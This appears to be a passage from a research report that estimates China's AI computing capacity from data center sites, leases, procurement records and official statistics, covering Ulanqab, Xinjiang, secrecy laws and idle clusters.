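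The first public sign of DeepSeek's interest in Ulanqab was job advertisements in April 2026. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reports senior openings there for people to deliver and run data centers, at up to 30,000 yuan a month. At the end of July, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek was planning about one gigawatt of capacity in the city and wanted part of the site running by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*). 虎嗅网 adds that DeepSeek would build some of the capacity and lease the rest.

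DeepSeek did not comment, and The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* lists the cost, the chip suppliers and the construction schedule as unclear. Of these, the chip suppliers matter most for estimating compute. If the whole gigawatt went to the computers, it would power about 480,000 H100e with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, or about 1.2 million with the chips in Colossus 2.

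The reports have some official support. Ulanqab's data bureau has listed DeepSeek alongside Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with large-model training projects in the city, according to 虎嗅网. By September, The Star was describing both DeepSeek and Z.ai as "erecting" gigawatt sites in the north and north-west. Z.ai's site had no public location, and that description narrows it only to a region of several provinces.

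Other announcements in Ulanqab mix present and future capacity. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus there that it called the world's largest single AI computing facility. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) notes that the two gigawatts Envision advertised are planned capacity. The data center company GDS has signed an agreement with the city to invest over 30 billion yuan in five years, according to BTW Media, but the agreement doesn't show that GDS has ordered any chips.

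### Guizhou and the other inland clusters

Guizhou, a province in the south-west, started attracting data centers in 2013, long before the national policy. It now has dozens, including Huawei's largest, and Tencent and Apple also have sites there, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). Apple's site stores its Chinese users' data, because a 2017 law requires foreign companies to keep such data in China.

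In June 2026, more than 20 large data centers were under construction in the Gui'an cluster, according to 湖北日报's *瓦特”“比特”的联手之路* (2026). The newspaper also reports that, once running, they will be able to train 100 models at a time, each with around 100 billion parameters (internal numbers). It is hard to estimate the data centers' compute from this claim, because the estimate depends on how long each model would take to train.

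The Horinger New Area is growing at a similar pace. In June, developers had more than 30 data center buildings under construction within three kilometres of each other, and a local official told 央视财经 that all of them were for AI. Qingyang was one of the smaller clusters when Sinocities surveyed them in 2024. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that Qingyang had over 100,000 petaflops by the end of 2025 and that the provincial government wants 150,000 in 2026.

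| Place | Built or operating | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 720,000 racks, of which 460,000 operate | 22 projects | DeepSeek, about 1 GW; Envision, up to 2 GW; GDS, 30 billion yuan |
| Horinger New Area | Three Huawei buildings, among others | 26 computing centers (November 2026) | Up to 50 Huawei buildings (unconfirmed) |
| Gui'an | Huawei, Tencent and Apple sites, among others | More than 20 large data centers (June 2026) | 100 large models in training at once |
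| Qingyang | Over 100,000 petaflops (end of 2025) | A center with over 12,000 racks, nearly ready | 150,000 petaflops in 2026 |

The Horinger construction figure and the new Qingyang center come from state television, in 央视网's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026).

### The Xinjiang and Qinghai approvals

In July 2025 Bloomberg published a study of investment approvals, tenders and company filings in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two thinly populated western regions outside the eight hubs. It found plans for 39 data centers with more than 115,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (H100s and H200s), which nobody could then lawfully export to China. About 70% of the chips, or some 80,500, were to go to one state-owned site in Yiwu county, near the city of Hami in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

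Planning documents can show which chips a developer intends to install, which satellite images cannot. The energy company Nyocor, for example, planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers.

Reporters could confirm the plans and the construction work in Yiwu, but not that the operators had the chips or knew where to get them. People familiar with US investigations had not heard of the projects and doubted that any smuggling network could supply over 100,000 chips. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that there were around 25,000 restricted chips in all of China. That looks low beside ChinaTalk's later estimate, which implies about 410,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The plan was therefore less far-fetched than the officials thought, though one site would still have needed a large share of the national supply.

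Yiwu does have a working computing park. In October 2026, a newspaper reporter found two computing centers there running on wind and solar power (吴, 2026, *一线见闻录丨戈壁滩上“长出”算电协同样本*). Staff said the park served Chongqing, Sichuan and the east over dedicated lines, mainly for model training, scientific computing and industrial simulation.

The scale is much harder to establish. At eight chips to a server, 80,500 chips would need about 10,000 servers. In May 2026, Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) described one room at one of the two centers as having "hundreds of servers". *算电协同（上）* (杨 and 张, 2026) reports that a Yiwu operator supplies the carmaker Changan with 2,000 petaflops for its self-driving model, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. Neither figure is a total for the park, but both amount to far fewer than 80,500 chips.

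Regional targets are stronger evidence that the plan has not gone ahead in full. In June 2026 Xinjiang hoped to reach 60,000 petaflops by the end of the year (石, *开局“十五五” 奋楫新征程·聚焦新疆算力产业①丨 算力起势*, 2026). The Hoppers planned for Yiwu alone would have provided about 80,000. In Qinghai, a China Unicom park with 17,000 petaflops has over 70% of the province's capacity (新华网, *绿电赋能国产算力*, 2026), so the province has at most about 24,000. By its own account, the park has more than 10,000 Chinese-made chips.

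A plan that the Chongqing government issued in June 2026, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It calls for a cluster of at least 10,000 chips at the city's computing base in Xinjiang. This would be a modest goal if Xinjiang already had a cluster eight times as large selling capacity to Chongqing.

Officials could be leaving smuggled chips out of their totals, particularly since Bloomberg drew attention to them. The evidence against a full Yiwu cluster is therefore indirect, though several sources agree. Finding Hopper chips at the site would no longer prove smuggling, because the United States now licenses some H200 sales.

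### From hub to frontier training

There are good reasons to look for frontier training in the western hubs. A training run doesn't serve users, so it can be far from them, and electricity is much cheaper in the west. It costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab and usually more than 0.6 in the east, according to 虎嗅网. A one-gigawatt data center uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so being in Ulanqab would save it at least 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $325 million) a year.

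Operators describe the same pattern. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that training was moving west and inference east, and that clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips had already moved inland. VNET describes its Ulanqab campus as oriented towards large language models. An engineer told 央视财经 that builders at Zhongwei have raised the ceilings of new halls from about 5 metres to 7.5 because AI servers there need more than 200 times as much optical fibre as ordinary ones. *中国推动算电协同促进数字经济高质量发展* (向 and 施, 2026) reports that some places have also tested moving the first and longest stage of training to hours when wind and solar power are plentiful. Delaying work in this way would make little sense for a service with users waiting.

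"Large-model training" in a Chinese planning document seldom means frontier training. Changan's contract in Yiwu is for a driving model. At Horinger, state television's examples of AI at work were a model for trading animal feed and a system that recognises cows' faces. Some of these uses need many AI chips, but they have little to do with matching the world's most capable models.

Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing to serve users directly. The network round trip takes about 4 milliseconds, according to Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. A chatbot's users would never notice that delay. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) presents the city as suited to both training and real-time inference. The policy's distinction between slow and urgent work is therefore least informative about Ulanqab, the best-known western site.

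Many buildings in the hubs do neither. Besides Apple's data centers, Sinocities lists facilities for three national banks at Horinger and a large presence of state telecom companies there and at Zhongwei. Ulanqab's own figures suggest a similar mix. Its data centers drew about 5.4 kilowatts for every petaflop of AI capacity, or about 4.5 after allowing for cooling, compared with roughly 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus. Ulanqab's power and capacity figures are some months apart, but correcting for that would probably widen the gap, since power use has been rising. Ordinary servers and storage would explain the gap, as would large numbers of H20 chips. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses H20s at Zhangbei, and Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers.

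A search confined to the west would also miss large sites elsewhere. Zhangbei belongs to the older cluster near Beijing, and BloombergNEF still ranks the Yangtze River Delta as China's most competitive location for data centers. Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, has built a very large facility near Datong in Shanxi, a province without a hub. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) gives the official count of clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips as 42 at the end of 2025. One of the largest to open since then is in Zhengzhou, in central China, outside all eight hubs. It has more than 60,000 Chinese-made chips and has been running since April 2026.

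## Company records, leases and Chinese limits on disclosure

A planning notice usually names a data center's developer, which may rent the finished halls to another company. Analysts look for the tenant in landlords' filings, lease announcements, tenders and job advertisements. These records contain little about ByteDance, the largest commercial tenant, and state secrecy is only part of the reason.

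### Linking a building to a tenant

News of a lease usually comes from the landlord, which wants investors to know it has filled its data centers but has less reason to name the customer. GDS Holdings, a US-listed landlord, describes its customers by type, as mainly large cloud providers and internet companies. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all fit that description.

Combining documents can narrow down which companies might be using a data center. For example, Epoch AI tentatively links ByteDance to VNET's campus in Ulanqab. The city data bureau's list of companies with large-model training projects in Ulanqab supports this link because it includes ByteDance, but the list covers the whole city and names several other companies.

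Job advertisements can show which AI companies are planning data centers, and sometimes where. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One was for a DeepSeek data center job in Inner Mongolia, where such advertisements were the first public clue to the company's planned gigawatt site. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centers, and Moonshot was hiring staff to coordinate rented cloud capacity with its own computing centers. Those postings show that the two companies intend to have their own sites, but they don't give the locations.

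Most locations in job postings don't help find chips. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, where the engineers work, and engineers there can use chips in Inner Mongolia remotely.

The skills listed in the postings are more informative. One ByteDance posting sought an engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips, which the company had earlier planned to keep for training. A data hall full of Nvidia chips is therefore weaker evidence of training than that plan suggested. Another ByteDance posting favoured applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or chips from its Chinese competitor Cambricon. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the first and largest stage of training big models. The postings gave no quantities of compute and did not mention foreign cloud services.

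### SemiAnalysis's model of the whole country

The research company SemiAnalysis has tried to map the industry building by building. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) introduce a model of more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators. They put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. The Chinese total excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects with planned delivery dates and another 30 gigawatts of announcements.

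The 24 gigawatts covers data centers of every kind, including those that store files or serve videos, and SemiAnalysis has not yet added a separate count of AI capacity. If ChinaTalk's national estimate is right, about 1.8 million H100e are inside China. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, they would need roughly 3.7 gigawatts, or 15% of the total. The true share depends on the mix of chips, but most of the 24 gigawatts is probably used for other computing or not used at all.

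Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If 24 gigawatts is near the top of that range, the bottom is about 1.6 gigawatts. A national total that low is very unlikely, because Ulanqab's data centers alone drew an average of about 0.92 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things.

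Outsiders cannot check most of SemiAnalysis's own figure. The company sells the model, and only paying subscribers can read the part of the article that covers the large tenants one by one. Its *Datacenter Industry Model*, the global product that the Chinese model extends, is for large cloud companies, chip vendors and investors. These customers know parts of the market well and would probably notice a gross error, which is some reason to trust the total. But they have little reason to publish a correction, and because SemiAnalysis sells data, it benefits if people think the free estimates are bad.

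The model includes tenants identified building by building, along with allocations based on the leading operators' customer mix. For example, if a landlord has ten equal halls and one customer takes 60% of the capacity, an analyst can credit that customer with six halls without knowing which six. That may be enough for an investor, but an inspector would need to know which halls they were.

### ByteDance and the tenant problem

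According to Everlyn and colleagues, ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the data center capacity that developers have delivered in China, and rents nearly all of what it occupies. Its share of the 24-gigawatt total is almost 5 gigawatts. VNET's Ulanqab campus would account for less than 5% of that share even if ByteDance filled it. Much of the rest must power ordinary servers for ByteDance's video and shopping apps, but there is little in public records to show which halls those are.

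Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reported combined capital spending of $20 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Such accounts seldom give addresses, but they set a rough limit on how much a company can have built or bought. There is no equivalent figure for ByteDance, which Everlyn and colleagues consider the largest spender of all, because it is private and doesn't publish the accounts that a listed company must.

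When a company rents data center space, its landlord holds the records of the site. Under a wholesale lease, the landlord typically supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers, so even the landlord's complete records might not list the chips. GDS and VNET, the only Chinese data center landlords with shares listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. But since 2024 they have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba.

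The other two-thirds went to landlords that foreign investors follow less closely. Several of the largest have never listed their shares, and state telecom carriers own about a third of national capacity. An analyst who relies on American filings will therefore miss most of the important leases. Local approvals, tenders and other companies' Chinese-language filings can supply some of the missing information, but working through them is much slower.

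Companies can withhold this information without a secrecy law. Private AI companies in the United States don't publish their leases either, though analysts there have more permits and county records to use instead.

### Secrecy laws and their reach

A foreign researcher may be unable to find a tenant's name because it is a state secret, because a private contract keeps it confidential, or because it is in a Chinese-language public notice that nobody has read. Secrecy law matters most in the first case, though it can also discourage people from talking about the other two.

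The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect on May 1, 2024. It defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures. The fields it lists include defence, economic development, and science and technology, and a matter qualifies only if leaking it could harm national security or interests. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret. The national secrecy authority, alone or with other central bodies, sets the scope for other matters. Implementing rules in force since September 2024 require agencies with classification powers to draw up lists, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

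The law's definition of state secrets doesn't mention data centers, and Article 4 requires officials to disclose whatever other laws require them to disclose. Local governments publicise their computing projects, which they would hardly do if the existence of a large commercial data center were normally a state secret. The number and type of chips inside could be more sensitive, and the law's broad categories give an employee little help in judging whether they are.

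Lawyers disagree about how far the rules reach beyond formal state secrets. Article 64 also protects "work secrets", a lesser category of information whose release would have some harmful effect. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) warns that the term is unclear, could cover information from ordinary research and due diligence, and may lead to self-censorship. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* reads the article more narrowly, as applying mainly to government bodies, and notes that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. The older law supports the narrower reading, but even on that reading, a county official could get in trouble for telling a foreign caller who rents a building.

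The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 1, 2023, is vaguer. It covers any documents, data, materials or items related to national security without defining those terms, according to the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023), which warned of legal risks for companies, journalists, academics and researchers. Global Times reported that a Chinese ministry rejected such readings and said the law targets a very small number of illegal acts and does not restrict lawful data activities.

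Each government has an interest in its own interpretation, so enforcement is better evidence. Faegre Drinker's *China enacts updated counterespionage law* describes raids in 2023 on the consulting firms Capvision and Bain and on Mintz Group, which investigates companies for clients. Several Capvision and Mintz employees were detained. The authorities were already using powers from 2017 rules, so the danger to researchers predates the new law. Asking people in the industry is an ordinary way to find out who rents a data hall, and the raids gave those people a good reason not to answer.

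### Foreign access to Chinese databases

Some information is public within China but harder to get from abroad. Bloomberg (2023) reported that overseas users had lost access to the company registry data sold by Wind, a financial information service. Two similar services, Qichacha and TianYanCha, had also been inaccessible outside the mainland for some time. Registry data can show who owns the shell company named on a planning notice, so losing it makes it harder to trace a building to its owner. However, more than ten overseas customers said they could still use Wind's other data.

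CNKI, a large database of academic work, cut off international users' access to theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Theses and proceedings might describe the cluster that ran an experiment. Researchers told the publication that they had still been able to continue their work.

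At least some of these limits seem to have been deliberate. McFall (2023), in *China clamps down on access to public data*, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that they were partly a response to American think tanks' research on links between China's civilian and military technology. The records still exist after a database is closed to foreigners, which creates a market for companies that can still get them. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) described that market soon after the restrictions began. Public knowledge of China's data centers now depends partly on such vendors, whose customers can see more of the evidence than other readers.

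### Supercomputer rankings

China's withdrawal from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a clearer case of official secrecy. Chinese institutions stopped submitting their fastest machines around 2021, after the United States placed trade restrictions on more Chinese supercomputing organisations. A scientist involved told a reporter that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with America, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, has long said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

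Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* recounts that specialists learned of two undisclosed Chinese supercomputers, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers that competed for a supercomputing prize. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* found that China's domestic ranking also left them out.

In June 2026 China returned to the TOP500 ranking in first place with a new machine, LineShine. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) places it at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and lists its power as about 42 megawatts. LineShine was still first in November, although China had only 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026). Its processors are Chinese-designed, so disclosing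 the machine did not reveal a foreign supplier that the US government could cut off.

The rankings reveal little about frontier AI. LineShine has no AI chips and came only fourth on a test that resembles the arithmetic of AI training. Its score on that test, 7.92 exaflops (7,920 petaflops), is about the 16-bit peak of 8,000 H100s, or a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. A system's absence from the list also doesn't prove that it is secret. Colossus 2 is publicly known but was not in the June top ten.

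### Military and state-laboratory clusters

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publicly invites companies to bid for much of its smaller AI work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests had small budgets and schedules of three to six months. CSET has also collected 2,857 notices of military AI contract awards, which are useful for identifying suppliers.

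WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, looked more directly at hardware in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It reviewed over 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named particular chips, with Nvidia's A100 appearing in 177 and the H100 in 58. Some tenders failed, so a chip's appearance in a record doesn't prove that the buyer received it. McFaul and Bresnick describe further requests from PLA units in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

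| Buyer | What the record covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology | A 474-node cluster, about $55 million | WireScreen |
| Joint Logistics Support Force | GPU time from a commercial provider, about $2.8 million | WireScreen |
| PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s, May 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA unit | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with V100 or A100 chips available, July 2024 | McFaul and Bresnick |

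The largest contract that WireScreen documented was for the university's cluster. If every node had eight H100s, the cluster would have about 3,800 H100e, less than 5% of Horinger's total. That assumption is generous, given the price of about $116,000 a node. Sixteen H100s are enough to run or adapt an existing model but far too few to train a frontier one. University purchases look similarly small in the public record. The contracts that C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) examined included at least 56 restricted chips.

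Procurement records can also mislead about where military computing happens and which chips it uses. The Joint Logistics Support Force bought GPU time on chips in a commercial data center, so there is no military building to find. Other units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so their purchases look like orders for domestic equipment.

McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't show how extensively the PLA uses American chips. To their knowledge, commercial companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and the PLA has asked suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. If the PLA can adapt those models, it has less need for its own frontier training cluster.

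That is a reason to doubt that a large secret cluster exists, but the small tenders are little further evidence. The PLA would not advertise a classified cluster on a public procurement site, so outsiders would see the same small tenders whether or not it had one. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together, and its author has less confidence in that number than in any other in the estimate. Outsiders learned about OceanLight and Tianhe-3 because scientists wanted credit for work they had done on them. People training a model for a classified programme would not have that reason to publish.

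The public evidence has also become harder to check. The tenders behind the CSET study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

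## Official capacity figures, empty buildings and idle chips

The Chinese government discloses little about individual clusters, but every few months it announces the country's total AI computing capacity. The figure for the end of September 2026 was 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *9月底中国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). One EFLOPS (exaflops) is 1,000 petaflops. Analysts can convert the total into H100-equivalents only by making assumptions that they can't check against the announcements. The total also doesn't show how many of the chips are idle.

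### What officials count

Officials call AI capacity "intelligent computing power". The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from China's industry ministry (MIIT), defines an intelligent computing center as one that uses GPUs and other specialised chips, alongside ordinary processors, for AI work. This definition covers many chips far too weak for frontier training. The *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the ministry's think tank (CAICT), puts 2024 sales of AI accelerators in China at more than 2.7 million. The business magazine Caijing cautiously estimated that China added about 1 million Nvidia and Huawei chips that year.

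CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* describes how the think tank used to estimate capacity. For each of the previous six years, it multiplied the number of AI servers shipped by the average performance of a server that year, then added up the results. This counted every server that had shipped, even if it had not been installed. For computing of all kinds in 2021, this method gave 202 EFLOPS, while the ministry counted only 140 in data centers. Recent announcements don't explain how officials compile the current figure, so it could mean chips shipped or chips installed.

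The ministry most likely also switched its measure of intelligent computing from 32-bit to 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster. It put the total at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later a vice minister gave the figure as 788 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). China could hardly have installed the equivalent of 700,000 H100s in half a year under export controls. The ministry's 2023 plan had implied a target of about 105 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, so 90 a year earlier was roughly on schedule, while 788 would have been more than seven times the target. The reporter 谷 wrote that the market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, which fits the newer figure.

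| End of | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e, if 16-bit and dense |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The December and July figures come from the National Data Administration and the rest from briefings on the industry ministry's work. Vice minister Zhang Yunming announced the March figure, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The July figure is high for one month into the ministry's third quarter, so the two agencies may count slightly differently. The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, including some clusters of 100,000 or more chips, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing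 capacity by 2030* (2026).

### Converting the total to H100-equivalents

Dividing an H100's score of about 15,800 under the US export rules by 16 bits gives a speed of 0.99 petaflops. For the end-2025 total, which Xinhua gives in 16-bit terms, the conversion is then:

1,590,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

H100-equivalents are normally based on 8-bit speeds, but the choice of precision makes little difference here because an A100 or an H20 has about the same speed relative to an H100 at either precision.

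The larger uncertainty is whether the official figure adds up "dense" speeds, at which chips perform every multiplication, or "sparse" ones. Nvidia advertises both for chips such as the H100. The sparse speed is twice as high, but a chip reaches it only when it can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. If officials used sparse speeds, the total would equal only 0.8 million H100e. An analyst who mistook the figure for 8-bit performance would also get 0.8 million, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At full 32-bit precision, an H100 reaches only about 0.067 petaflops, so the total would imply an impossible 24 million H100s.

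The growth in the second half of 2025 is a reason to treat the official figures with caution. If the figures are dense, China added about 0.8 million H100e in six months, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the Chinese-made chips in the country. IDC had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, and the official figure was 53% higher. Chip supply may have grown faster than IDC expected, but officials may also have started counting facilities they had previously missed, or used the more generous speeds that manufacturers quote. The series is good evidence that capacity is growing quickly, but weaker evidence of the total.

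Comparing official capacity figures with other statistics can be very misleading. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March figure with China's machines in the TOP500 and reported talk of a "dark pool" of compute. The ratio of 6,000 is almost no evidence of hidden AI chips, because the TOP500 measures speed with 64-bit numbers and China's fastest machines were missing from it at the time.

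All these totals also measure peak speed. CAICT found that 40–50% of peak is a good result for a cluster training a large model, so even a busy cluster delivers about half of its official capacity at best.

Official statistics break down computing capacity only by province or city. Shanghai had 100 EFLOPS in July 2025. Shenzhen's figure for March 2025 was more than 62 EFLOPS, including centers still under construction. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for the province, but that total doesn't show which of Jiangsu's 284 data centers hold the capacity.

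Regional figures may be on a different scale from the national one. In March 2025 the eight national hubs had about 174 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, based on numbers in CAICT's report. That is 22% of the national total for June 2025. By March 2026 the hubs' share was more than 80%, according to CGTN (2026). Chips cannot have moved that fast, so the earlier hub figure was probably on the old scale or covered fewer sites.

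### How China overbuilt

The central government encouraged cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, and local governments offered subsidies to attract projects. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, counted more than 30 cities developing such centers. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered large facilities up to 50% off their electricity if they used Chinese chips. Such subsidies continue in Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, which subsidises both computing and power and has a 2 billion yuan fund to support their infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

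These incentives rewarded construction more than use. A local official could cite a new building and a presence in a favoured industry before the building had any customers. Investors behaved much like speculative property developers, building first and looking for customers later.

Demand briefly seemed to justify the construction. In 2023 so many Chinese companies set out to train their own models that the press called it the "battle of the hundred models". A strategic planner at one large technology company said the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for A100s, H100s and their Chinese variants, and had bought up small distributors' stock. ChinaTalk described the rush and its aftermath in early 2025, drawing on articles in Caijing and the technology publication TMTPost. An expert told TMTPost that many buyers came from outside the industry and thought they could make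 money by hoarding hardware. They put chips into whatever data center they could find, without the skills to keep a large cluster running.

By 2024 many of these companies had given up. Of 188 models the government had approved by October 2024, only about 10% were still in training, and the developers of nearly half had turned to applications. ChinaTalk's editor warns that the original article gives no source for these figures. Caijing also found that demand for training was slowing, because the leading companies had nearly caught up with GPT-4 and the next generation of models had not arrived. Ordinary use of AI was growing fast, but was not yet enough to make up for the slowdown.

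Local governments and state-owned companies had the smallest known spending of the three main groups of investors. Caijing found at least 27.5 billion yuan of their projects out to tender between January and October 2024. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan over the whole year, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course to spend more than 130 billion. Idle capacity was worst among local governments and telecom operators, partly because they had bought Chinese chips that were harder to use. The largest technology companies, which do most of China's frontier training, were less affected.

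### Idle chips and sham clusters

TMTPost estimated that China's AI computing centers supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them, or about a third. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Half a year has roughly 4,400 hours, so the centers had the equivalent of about 390,000 chips available around the clock, and customers used the equivalent of about 130,000.

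A third is below the 40–60% that the same article gives as reasonable for a public cloud, but within its 25–40% range for a government one. Both ranges are well below 100% because providers need spare capacity for busy periods. The article puts privately run equipment at no more than 5%. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were lobbying the government at the time to move more computing into clouds, so they had an interest in making other arrangements look wasteful.

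An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguished between clusters of 10,000 chips that could train one large model and those that could not:

- In a "fake" cluster, a company owns 10,000 chips but has spread them over several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a "pseudo" cluster, all 10,000 chips are in one data center, but the operator divides them among separate jobs and can't use them for a single large model.
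- In a "true" cluster, a fast network and scheduling software let all the chips work on one model.

An also works for a company that sells access to large clusters, and ChinaTalk gives no count of each type. But CAICT, a state think tank with little reason to exaggerate a failure of government policy, described a similar problem in November 2025. It wrote that use of AI computing centers varied widely, and that those built by local governments and state investment companies in particular needed to be more useful. According to CAICT, a center with around 100 petaflops, equivalent to about 100 H100s, can adapt and run small models, while training a large one from scratch takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips. Some local centers do seem busy, such as Ningbo's, which has reported more than 80% use since it opened in January 2023.

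The ministry now counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). That wording would include "pseudo" clusters as well as true ones, so far fewer than 52 sites may be ready for a large training run.

### Occupancy and spare capacity in 2026

The average share of racks in use in Chinese data centers rose from just over 55% in 2021 to 71.4% in June 2026. The newer figure is easy to misread because Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls it simply the "utilization rate" of computing facilities. CCTV News specifies that it refers to racks, like the 76% that Epoch AI used for Horinger. The national figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and a rack counts as occupied even if its machines are idle.

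China had more than 13.7 million standard racks in operating facilities at the end of 2025. If occupancy was already about 71%, nearly 4 million of them were empty, more than five times Ulanqab's total.

The government has tried to slow construction and find users for existing data centers. Its 2023 plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the racks were in use. ChinaTalk reported that by late 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, except possibly those that used Huawei chips and were in one of the eight hubs. Dezhou, a city in Shandong, required the winning bidder for a 200 million yuan center to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum annual revenue.

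Towns and counties across China kept competing for data centers despite these measures, as *Backlash vs boom* (Chen 2026) reported in July 2026. The coastal town of Shatian plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a center that will have 30,000 petaflops. Some experts told Chen they feared overbuilding.

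Cities are also pooling spare capacity so that customers elsewhere can rent it. By July 2025 Shanghai's platform offered more than 18,000 petaflops from telecom operators, Alibaba, Baidu and others, including centers as far away as Karamay in Xinjiang. A smaller platform in Wuxi combined 20 centers with 3,555 petaflops in total, or about 180 H100-equivalents per center. It had found 17 corporate customers and sold about 24 million yuan of computing. This pooling helps companies that need a few chips, but it doesn't by itself turn 20 small centers into one training cluster.

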